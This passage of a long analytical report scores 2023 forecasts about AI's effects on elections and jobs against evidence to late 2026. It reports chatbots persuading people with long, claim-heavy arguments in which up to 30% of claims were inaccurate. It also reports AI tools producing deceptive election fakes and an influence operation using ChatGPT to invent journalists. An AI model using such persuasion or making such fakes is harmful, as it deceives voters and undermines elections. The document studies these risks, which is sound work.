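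Some people think the warnings prevented the surge. Sixteen American states passed laws on AI in elections, Meta made political advertisers disclose their use of AI, and Meta and OpenAI said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the candidates. Daniel Schiff told Tuquero he believed this attention had mattered. It may well have reduced the number of AI images, but it cannot explain why cheap fakes were so much more common, since people who could not get a fake from ChatGPT could still make one with a downloadable model. Even if the warnings were useful because they helped prevent a surge, their forecast was still wrong.

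### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Romania

Three episodes come up in nearly every discussion of AI and elections, and AI had a different part in each.

Days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, audio clips spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. ABC News' *AI is helping shape the 2024 presidential race* noted that the clips were AI-generated impersonations. They appeared during the legally required media silence before polling day, when Slovak media had little room to rebut them. Releasing damaging material that late is an old tactic. Šimečka's party finished second to Robert Fico's Smer, but this does not show that the clips decided the result.

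In January 2024, Democrats in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A New Orleans street magician made the audio for a political consultant and said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. The Federal Communications Commission banned AI voices in robocalls within weeks and fined the consultant $6 million. New Hampshire also charged him with felonies, but a jury acquitted him in 2025. Here too AI supplied the voice, but the message was a fixed recording that a human impersonator could have made. Tuquero observed that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated the tactic.

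Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom pollsters had given little chance, won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December, two days after the president declassified intelligence reports on the campaign. The court's ruling mentioned the opaque use of artificial intelligence, alongside undeclared campaign money, but the intelligence reports mostly described a coordinated network of TikTok accounts and paid influencers who promoted Georgescu. These methods of spreading a message work equally well with genuine videos of a candidate. The case is strong evidence that online manipulation can derail an election, but it provides little evidence about how much AI-made disinformation appeared.

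### Elections in 2025

Two European campaigns in October 2025 suggest that the fakes were improving and that politicians were becoming more comfortable with them. Shortly before Ireland's presidential election, a fabricated news bulletin spread on Facebook. It imitated the national broadcaster, RTÉ, and showed the frontrunner, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She denounced it and won easily.

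This was the kind of last-minute hoax that people had feared in 2024. It fits less well with Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates, because a convincing bulletin with familiar presenters and the candidate's own face and voice would have been hard to produce for a few hundred dollars without AI.

In the Netherlands, a Facebook page posted AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans, the leader of the main left-wing alliance. Reporters traced the page to two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom, and Wilders apologized the day before the vote.

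American campaigns were also using AI in attack ads by autumn 2025. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* described one with a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and another aimed at Zohran Mamdani, who was running for mayor of New York. In November, Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake of his opponent, Jon Ossoff, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). However, PolitiFact reported that a study published that month found campaigns were wary of generative AI because they expected the press and public to react badly. At the end of 2025, nobody had published evidence that deepfakes and other AI-made ads were a noticeable share of political advertising.

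### The 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 election cycle. For the midterms, it published a first count in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and later reported at least $80 million of spending on AI ads in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026).

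| Wesleyan's count, 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | Ads from the Republican side | Ads with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| 15 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | 27% |

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to a report by the journalism institute Poynter, cited in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That total is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

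The dollar amounts are the ad-tracking firm AdImpact's estimates of what sponsors paid to show the ads on television and online. Producing them cost far less, and Republicans told Axios that AI ads were cheaper and easier to produce than ordinary commercials. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about distribution seems to hold up fairly well here, since campaigns that could make ads almost for free still had to spend $187 million to show them to voters. The argument also explains why AI took off in advertising, because a campaign with a budget can buy the audience that a troll farm would have to attract.

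Wesleyan's researchers find the ads by looking for AI disclaimers, following reports from the press and AdImpact, and checking ads that their coders flag as suspicious. They call the result an undercount because no federal rule requires a label and subtle uses are easy to miss. Some of the growth between May and September may come from better searching, since the coders had only just started in May. But better searching can't account for a rise from $50,000 to $187 million, and 20 of the first 33 ads had premiered since the beginning of April.

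The true rate of labeling may be below 27%, because ads with a disclaimer are the easiest to find and are likely overrepresented among those that Wesleyan found. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that many ads went unlabeled even though 30 states required some form of disclaimer. Democrats paid for 12% of the ads in the October count. In an interview for *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, attributed the imbalance to the Republican Party's friendlier view of the technology.

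Not every AI ad is disinformation. Some sponsors used AI in place of stock footage of a handshake. But an ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a speech about God and gender that he never gave. Wesleyan's totals include both kinds of ad, and its published figures do not show how much was spent on each.

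AI ads were also still a small share of political ad spending. That spending had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), which would put AI's share at no more than about 2.7%. AdImpact's wider projection of $11.6 billion for the full cycle, reported by TV Technology, would put it at about 1.6%.

### Verdicts on volume and share

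| Claim, due by the 2024 elections | Measure and threshold | Verdict, end of 2025 | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume: people use AI to deceive voters in many documented cases | Two dozen cases worldwide | Borne out | Borne out |
| Share: AI makes a large part of election falsehoods | A tenth of those that fact-checkers catalogued | Overstated | Overstated |
| Advertising: AI-made ads become a regular part of American campaigns | 1% of spending on political ads | Overstated | Borne out late |
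| Deceptive advertising: the same, counting only ads that mislead | 1% of spending on political ads | Overstated | Cannot be scored |

The verdict on volume depends on a modest threshold, which the 35 deceptive political cases in WIRED's collection exceed. These lists are too incomplete to test the prediction if "tidal wave" meant thousands of fakes. If it meant fakes that large numbers of people saw, the Turing Institute's 27 viral items across the British, French and European elections suggest a verdict of "overstated".

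The conclusion that AI accounted for less than a tenth of election falsehoods in 2024 is firmer, although the evidence would be split at a threshold of 5%, since the News Literacy Project's figure is just above that and Meta's is well below. Nobody has since published a 2024 count that would change this conclusion. There is no comparable figure for 2026 yet, so the jump in advertising does not show that AI's share has risen past a tenth.

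The advertising verdict also depends on the threshold. At 5% of spending, the claim would still be overstated on the known figures, but it would pass if Wesleyan had missed only about half of the spending on ads made with AI. That is plausible if every use of AI counts. In a survey of political professionals that Greenwood cites, 83% said they used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. The largest measured growth came from domestic campaigns and their allies, who bought airtime under their own names, whereas the best-known warnings of 2023 were about propagandists, foreign governments and chatbots that persuade people one at a time.

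## Did AI-made political content change votes?

In 2023, Marcus, Altman and many others feared that AI would change how people voted. The count of fakes in 2024 and the jump in spending on AI-generated ads in 2026 don't show whether it did. The sceptics expected AI to change few votes, and researchers have since tested most of their reasons.

### The sceptics' three premises

The sceptics argued that lies were already easy to produce, that reaching people was the hard part, and that people who believed false stories mostly wanted to believe them. If all three premises are true, making lies even easier to produce should change very little.

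In their AI as Normal Technology post on the LLaMA leak, Narayanan and Kapoor took the first premise from Lazar, who had suggested that the cost of producing lies did not limit influence operations. This has held up well for images, video and articles, since cheaper tools brought no surge of fakes in 2024. The premise is much weaker for conversation. A troll farm cannot afford to pay people to chat with each of a million voters for 15 minutes, but a chatbot can do this at far lower cost. Narayanan and Kapoor recognized this exception in the same post, where they named personalized conversation, rather than cheaper messages, as probably the biggest threat.

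Narayanan and Kapoor supported the second premise by comparing propaganda to spam. They argued that a spammer's main problem is finding the tiny fraction of people who will fall for a scam, and cited a paper in which Cormac Herley claimed that Nigerian scammers write implausible emails on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. Jenna Burrell, who had spent years doing research on the ground, objected that the evidence did not support Herley's claim, and Narayanan and Kapoor added a note accepting her criticism. The premise does not depend on the scammer example.

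*Disinformation with LLMs*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, raised a more serious objection. It agreed that distribution was the harder problem but argued that LLMs might make that easier too, because operators could tune their text to get past platforms' filters for new posts. It said Meta would probably cope, but Twitter and smaller platforms might not. But posts that get past the filters still need an audience, and the fox8 accounts attracted few followers despite posting on Twitter for months.

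The third premise came mostly from Simon, Altay and Mercier. Simon and Altay returned to the subject after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), which cites studies in which fact-checks reliably corrected people's false beliefs but barely affected how they felt about a candidate or intended to vote. If correcting a false belief barely changes a vote, the belief was probably not the main reason for the vote.

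Simon and Altay reviewed six claims about AI and elections. Three were fears they had already answered in 2023. The others were that people would get their news through chatbots, that fakes would make people doubt what is real, and that people would form relationships with AI systems. Simon and Altay concluded that the large effects predicted for 2024 did not happen, and that older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more. They limited this conclusion to broadly democratic countries. They were assessing a forecast they had helped to make, but much of their case is based on research that other people did before ChatGPT existed.

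### How much do ordinary campaigns persuade?

Political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, whom Simon and Altay quote, combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections. The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero, as it was in nine more field experiments that they ran themselves.

Larger studies have found small effects or none. One social media campaign advertised to two million persuadable American voters for eight months and produced small differences in turnout. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates.

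These results give little reason to expect AI-made ads to change many votes, since they compete for the same distracted and mostly partisan audience. AI ads could still do better than ordinary ones if fakes were unusually convincing. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports a Utah Valley University study in which deepfakes were rated at least as credible as real videos and swayed opinion about as much. But if deepfakes persuade about as well as real videos, and real campaign videos change few votes, then most deepfakes will change few votes too. The exception would be a fake that shows a candidate doing something disastrous that no genuine footage could show.

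Labels may weaken the effect further. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants in which researchers added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos. When the disclaimers were noticeable, viewers paid closer attention to the videos but trusted them less. But this protects few voters, because most AI ads in the 2026 midterms had no label.

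### Chatbots that argue with voters

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from experiments in which people argued with a chatbot. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 LLMs. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

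The average conversation moved people 9.4 points toward the model's position. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The researchers also showed that a small open model, which could run on a laptop, became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o when a second model picked the best of its draft replies, so a propagandist would not need access to a leading company's systems.

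The study also measured the effects of conversation and personalization separately, testing both parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about personalized conversation. They were right about conversation, which was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. But tailoring the argument to information about the person added less than half a point on average, and never more than one point. This fits what Simon, Altay and Mercier had said about tailored messages.

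Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with claims that could be checked. The instructions and training that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate, and in the most persuasive setups almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate. However, telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that the errors were a side effect of producing so many claims.

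In a second set of experiments, which Lin and colleagues published in Nature in late 2025, conversations with AI shifted people's preferences between candidates. A preference between candidates is closer to a vote than agreement with a policy is.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI moved people about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for the canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary people. The debaters chose the issues, were given paid time to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

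Debaters did not significantly improve their results after eight hours of coaching in which they could see what the AI would have written in their place. The AI's advantage over them disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as they did. Without those limits, the AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Participants were also poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally associated with persuasion.

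Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI. These results count against the idea that people believe only what they already want to believe. Existing preferences may explain which political content people seek out, but they poorly predict how people respond in a long argument.

By contrast, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment in which a chatbot was no more persuasive than a campaign ad. The 5,267 participants either talked to the chatbot or watched an ad of 30 to 60 seconds about immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage. It is also much easier for a campaign to show someone a short video than to get them to have a conversation.

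### From a paid survey to a campaign

Participants in these studies were paid. A typical political conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to an unknown campaign for that long unpaid. Hackenburg and colleagues called this a critical bottleneck in 2025, because the long, information-heavy conversations that work best may be the hardest to reproduce outside a survey. The sceptics' second premise therefore applies to chatbots too, though the difficulty is now keeping people in the conversation rather than getting a message onto their screens.

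The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their newer experiments five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. It is impressive that one conversation with AI still had an effect months later, but a campaign would gain far more from conversations in the last week before an election than from conversations in the spring.

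The effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters a campaign reaches. As a rough example, suppose a campaign got 2% of voters to have an average conversation a month before polling day. A shift of 9.4 points among them would be about 0.19 points across the whole electorate. If 40% of that lasted the month, less than 0.1 points would remain, and that would be a change in agreement with a policy, not in votes. Reaching half the electorate would make the effect 25 times larger, but no campaign is known to have come close to that.

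Agreement does not always lead to action either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether chatbots could get British adults to sign a real petition with their name and email address, or give money to the organization behind it. The chatbots did move people to act, but changes in attitude and behavior did not necessarily go together, and the fact-heavy approach that changed opinions most was less effective at producing action. In a charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI raised average donations by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

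Participants in the 2026 experiments did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Real voters might know, and might refuse to talk to a machine. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and the UK to imagine that a human campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them. It reports that people reacted more negatively when the campaign used AI and when it tried to change their minds. Reactions to an imaginary message are fairly weak evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that studies have not found that labeling written messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. Labels may therefore do more to deter people from starting a conversation with an AI than to reduce its influence on those who do.

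By 2026, political campaigns and covert influence operations were both using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, according to reports that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. Altman's "interactive disinformation" is therefore technically possible, and people are trying something like it, but nobody has shown that it changed many votes in a real election.

### What covert operations achieved

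OpenAI's October 2026 report described operators who were better at finding an audience than those the company had caught in 2024. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 fabricated stories for small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the stories seemed authentic enough that legitimate outlets published them.

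The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in October 2026 that the same operation's AI-written social media comments appeared to attract little attention. OpenAI also found a Russian operation that set up a front research center in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of its claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

Both operations got further by using the credibility of real institutions or people than by posting large amounts of text. The Iranian articles needed editors willing to print them, and the Russian center hired locals who apparently did not know whom they were working for. This supports the sceptics' view that distribution is the main obstacle, but it also shows that AI can help with distribution by making an imaginary reporter more believable. An official denial proves that a story reached someone important but does not show how many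 voters believed it, and OpenAI can see what its users write more easily than what readers do afterward.

Better safeguards do not explain the limited success of AI-made political content, because fakes remained easy to make. Between February and August 2026, Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, tested AI tools with requests for deceptive election material. Every tool produced convincing fakes, such as a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and an official-looking memo about millions of ineligible voters. Some safeguards had weakened by October. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta's chatbot made a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT's safeguards had improved, and it now produced cartoons instead of realistic scenes.

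### The 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms were a harder test of the sceptics' view than the 2024 elections because the fakes looked better and campaigns used them far more. In 2024, campaigns had feared a public backlash, and AI images often had visible flaws such as extra fingers, according to The American Prospect (2026).

Early assessments found no sign that AI-made political content decided any races. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for NPR that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the result. Most of the AI ads came from the Republican side, yet Democrats won both chambers of Congress and did better than expected from the polls.

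James Talarico, who was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his race against Ken Paxton in Texas. The group Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made ads about him within several days. PolitiFact described one in which a lifelike Talarico appeared to call Jesus "a radical feminist" while a woman hurried her children past him.

His victory does not prove that the ads failed, because he might have won by more without them. In Indonesia, the Golkar party released an AI video in 2024 in which the dead dictator Suharto endorsed its candidates, and NPR (2024) noted that Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, soon won the presidency. That does not prove that the video worked, because he might have won without it. The midterms make a large effect in the Republicans' favor less likely, but a national swing toward the Democrats could easily hide a small one.

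Few Americans got election information from chatbots. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used one for information about the 2026 election. Researchers who examined chatbot records found that most political questions were requests for facts, such as the date of an election, rather than for advice on whom to vote for. In a separate test, chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote were generally 92% to 95% accurate, but less accurate in Spanish. Some voters could still have received a wrong answer about how to vote, but that is different from being persuaded to change their vote.

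### Did AI fakes damage trust?

Experts who spoke to CNA after the midterms thought the main harm might be deeper divisions and weaker trust rather than changed votes. According to Bode and Groome, election officials share part of this concern because they regard public trust as their most valuable asset and cannot control what AI tools produce. Daniel Schiff of Purdue told The Express Tribune (2026) that the damage to the credibility of elections "very much risks being supercharged". In December 2024, NPR quoted the view that fakes had polluted the information people relied on until they "just started to give up".

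AI-made political content could change votes in two ways. People might believe fakes and think worse of politicians or institutions, or they might stop believing genuine evidence. Politicians can exploit that doubt, as Trump did when he dismissed the photograph of Harris's rally as fake. Chatbots may be little help to voters who want to check such a claim, since most of those the Brennan Center tested could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even their own. But a few false denials do not show how many people believed them, or whether a politician would have found it harder to escape blame by calling the same photograph staged.

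Distrust of elections also has older causes. Open Measures, a company that monitors harmful content online, describes in *After the Vote* how thousands of accounts spread rumors of fraud during the midterms. The rumors grew out of reports of power outages and machine errors, and later out of misread voting data. They faded considerably after Trump said he was willing to accept the results. The rumors didn't depend on deepfakes, and a short statement from a trusted politician seems to have done more to calm them than any tool for detecting fakes could have.

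The warnings may also have contributed to distrust. Simon and Altay argue that alarm about AI and elections could reduce people's trust in democracy and their satisfaction with it. To separate the effects of warnings and fakes, researchers would need to compare similar people who saw different amounts of each, and a general survey of trust does not provide that comparison.

### Verdicts on effect

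| Claim | Measure and threshold | Verdict, end of 2025 | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made falsehoods cause a large swing in a major national election in 2024 | 3 points of the national vote | Overstated | Overstated |
| AI-made falsehoods tip a very close national election in 2024 | A different winner | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| Chatbots become able to change political views one to one by the end of 2025 | 5 points in a large experiment | Borne out | Borne out |
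| Chatbots change many votes in a real campaign by the end of 2025 | 1 point of the vote | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| AI fakes reduce trust in elections or genuine footage by the end of 2025 | A measurable fall caused by the fakes | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |

The first verdict is an inference, because no study measured how AI fakes affected a whole electorate. If fakes had reached a fifth of voters, those voters would have had to move 15 points on average to shift the national vote by 3. The most persuasive chatbot setup moved people's opinions about that far in a full conversation, but most fakes were images or short clips that people saw in passing. The claim would be impossible to score with a threshold of a tenth of a point.

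The verdict on what chatbots can do also depends on the threshold. At 10 points, the average conversation in the 2025 study would fall just short, although the best models passed that mark. The fourth claim needs evidence from an experiment that follows a large number of voters from an ordinary campaign's chatbot to their actual votes, and no one has run one yet.

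## Did generative AI reduce employment overall?

Governments count jobs and pay every month, but many of the 2023 warnings about work are hard to check against those counts because they had no number or date. Blumenthal feared that millions of workers would be displaced, and the pause letter asked whether people should automate away all the jobs. Four well-known estimates from that spring had numbers, but none was a forecast that AI would cut total employment by a given date.

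### The numbers of 2023

The most famous estimate came from Goldman Sachs. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, published in March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that the work exposed to automation worldwide was equivalent to 300 million full-time jobs. This total adds up parts of jobs, so four jobs that are each a quarter exposed count as one.

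As an illustration, the bank's economists assumed that AI would probably replace workers in jobs where at least half of the work was exposed and assist those in jobs where 10% to 49% was. On those assumptions, AI would replace workers in 7% of American jobs, assist them in 63% and not affect the other 30%. The economists expected most displaced workers to find new jobs. They also assumed that the effects would take ten years, starting when about half of businesses had adopted the technology. They considered these effects too uncertain to include in the bank's economic forecasts.

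In the same month, researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania estimated that LLMs could affect at least 10% of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19% (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023, *GPTs are GPTs*). They did not predict when companies would adopt the models.

The other two estimates came from employers. In May 2023, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office roles. IBM had about 26,000 of these, and he could see AI and automation replacing 30% of them, or roughly 7,800 jobs, within five years. The World Economic Forum's 2023 jobs report, based on a survey of 803 companies, covered 673 million jobs. It projected that 83 million of these would disappear by 2027 and 69 million new ones would appear, a net loss of 14 million, or 2%. AI was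 one of many causes, along with slow growth and high prices. Twice as many companies expected AI to create jobs as expected it to destroy them.

### How an exposure score works

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Eloundou and colleagues started from O\*NET, an American database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters, and separately GPT-4, then gave the tasks one of three labels:

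- **E0, not exposed:** an LLM would save little time or lower the quality.
- **E1, directly exposed:** ChatGPT or a similar tool could cut the time by at least half without lowering the quality.
- **E2, exposed with extra software:** an LLM alone could not do this, but a program built on one could.

Each occupation has a low score, which counts only E1 tasks, and a high score, which counts E1 and E2 tasks equally. The main score gives E2 tasks half weight, because someone still has to build the software.

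The human raters gave writers and authors a main score of 82.5% and a high score of 100%. The high score means that they classed every task as E1 or E2. The main score counts E2 tasks at half weight, so the 17.5-point gap means that E2 tasks make up 35% of the total and E1 tasks 65%.

If all of a writer's tasks took equal time, halving the time spent on E1 tasks would save 13 hours of a 40-hour week, and doing the same for E2 tasks would save another 7. A publisher could respond by firing half its writers. It could also keep them all and publish twice as much, or cut its prices and sell more. The exposure score is the same in each case, and Eloundou and colleagues said that their measure does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them.

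The scores are also rough. The share of workers with more than half of their tasks exposed is 3% on the low score, 19% on the main score and up to 49% on the high one. The raters were the researchers and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and few had experience of the jobs they rated. On the main score, the human raters and GPT-4 agreed only about two-thirds of the time. Treating every task as equally important gave barbers surprisingly high exposure.

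### From "exposed" to "lost"

Journalists and social media users soon made Goldman's estimate sound much more alarming. Canadian HR Reporter's *'Significant disruption'* had "300 million jobs at risk" in its headline, although the article used the word "expose" and mentioned new jobs. Silicon Republic went further with the headline *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts*. In a Twitter thread that April, Banks (2023) wrote that Goldman predicted "300 million jobs will be lost to automation."

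"At risk" omits the economists' view that AI would help in most exposed jobs. "Could replace" treats 300 million as a count of whole jobs. Banks's "will be lost" states a conditional estimate as a forecast and omits the new jobs the economists expected. Anyone scoring the 2023 predictions has to distinguish these versions, because a reader who remembers Banks's will think Goldman was badly wrong.

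### Did the mix of jobs change?

If AI were eliminating jobs on a large scale, the most exposed occupations should shrink relative to the rest. The best-known test of this is the Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), which covers the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The paper uses a dissimilarity index, the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the mix at the starting date. If clerks fell from 10% to 8% of all workers and nurses rose from 5% to 7%, the index would be 2 points.

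The mix had changed a little faster than in earlier periods. The index reached about 7 points between 1996 and 2002, as the internet spread. Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarized the study, put the recent change about one point above the internet-era pace. But the faster change began before generative AI was widely used. The Yale researchers also found no sign that an occupation's exposure to AI was related to changes in employment or unemployment. A 2026 update reached much the same result, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

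The blogger Dave Friedman objected that such tools cannot detect what AI is changing. A programmer who now spends the day checking AI's code is still a programmer in government statistics. He is right that the index misses changes within jobs, but this matters less when the question is how many jobs exist. A bigger problem for that question is that the index would not move if every occupation shrank by the same proportion. Unemployment figures help show whether that happened. The American rate was 4.1% in October 2026 and had been below 5% since September 2021, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

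Canadian data show a similar pattern. The Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations highly exposed to AI and in others. Growth was weaker among younger and less educated employees. Mehdi and Frenette warned that they could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. Other causes of job losses could therefore be mistaken for AI, but a growing economy could also hide jobs lost to it. In November 2026, another Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

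However, the Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find work. This can happen without a fall in total employment if companies keep their existing staff and hire fewer people. French data fit that explanation. Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, reports that fewer young people were getting permanent contracts in exposed occupations, but that fewer contracts were ending too. Total employment at companies that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

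### Pay and hours in Denmark

Occupation-level data cannot show which workers or employers use AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) addresses this by linking survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers to official records of pay and hours. The surveys took place in late 2023 and 2024 and covered 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces.

They then used difference-in-differences. In simplified form, this method measures how pay changed after ChatGPT's release for workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use, and subtracts the change for similar workers whose employers did not. The effect of a recession that hurt both groups equally would cancel out.

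Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), the updated version of Humlum and Vestergaard's paper, again found effects near zero and ruled out any above 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. It also found that most employers in these occupations had adopted chatbot initiatives and that new tasks, such as checking AI's output, were widespread. Some users had moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots were more useful, but too few had done so to raise average earnings.

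The effects were small partly because chatbots saved users only about 3% of their time, as Humlum and Vestergaard reported in 2025. That is roughly an hour in a 37-hour Danish week, compared with 13 hours or more in the writer example. Workers may use AI for only some of the tasks it could speed up, and they have to check the results.

This is the strongest evidence against large early job losses, because it compares people who had similar jobs but different access to AI. However, the comparison would miss a drop in demand that AI caused across a whole occupation, because that would hurt users and non-users alike. The results also cover chatbot use only up to late 2024, before companies had AI agents that could finish long tasks alone.

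### What employers and workers report

Surveys of employers mostly agree with the official records. Almost 90% of Canadian firms that adopted AI told Statistics Canada their employment levels had not changed, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*. The figure does not show whether the remaining firms grew or shrank, or by how much, and changes at a few very large employers could affect total employment more than changes at thousands of small ones.

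SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% said they had gotten a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement.

Three percent of the sample is only about 38 people, but the same share of the American workforce would be around five million. That would be a lot of lost jobs, even if new ones made up for them. The estimate is very uncertain, because workers often don't know why they lost a job and can't report jobs that employers decided not to advertise.

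### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Its monthly totals are the main source of headlines about AI layoffs. According to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's data, employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026. The total for the first eleven months of the year was 142,393, up 160% from the same period of 2025. The total since the firm began tracking AI as a reason in 2023 was 214,218.

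AI's share of announced job cuts rose from a little under 5% in the first eleven months of 2025 to 21% in the same months of 2026, partly because other cuts fell. Employers announced 692,510 cuts through November 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). Cuts for reasons other than AI fell by about half, and nearly half of that fall was in government. If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, the same number of AI cuts would have made up about 12% of them.

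Even the larger number is small for the United States, where employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in an ordinary month. All the cuts that employers have blamed on AI since 2023 add up to less than a fifth of that monthly total. Some of these have not happened yet, because Challenger counts planned cuts. Procter & Gamble, for example, announced in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

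Critics suspect that many companies use AI as an excuse for layoffs because automation sounds better to investors than weak sales or overhiring. The Globe and Mail pointed out that Amazon had attributed its own cuts to overhiring during the pandemic. It also cited a Harvard study in which layoffs were rising whether or not firms were adopting AI, and another study that linked fewer than 5% of American layoffs in 2025 to AI. That 5% figure may not be independent evidence, since it matches the share in Challenger's count.

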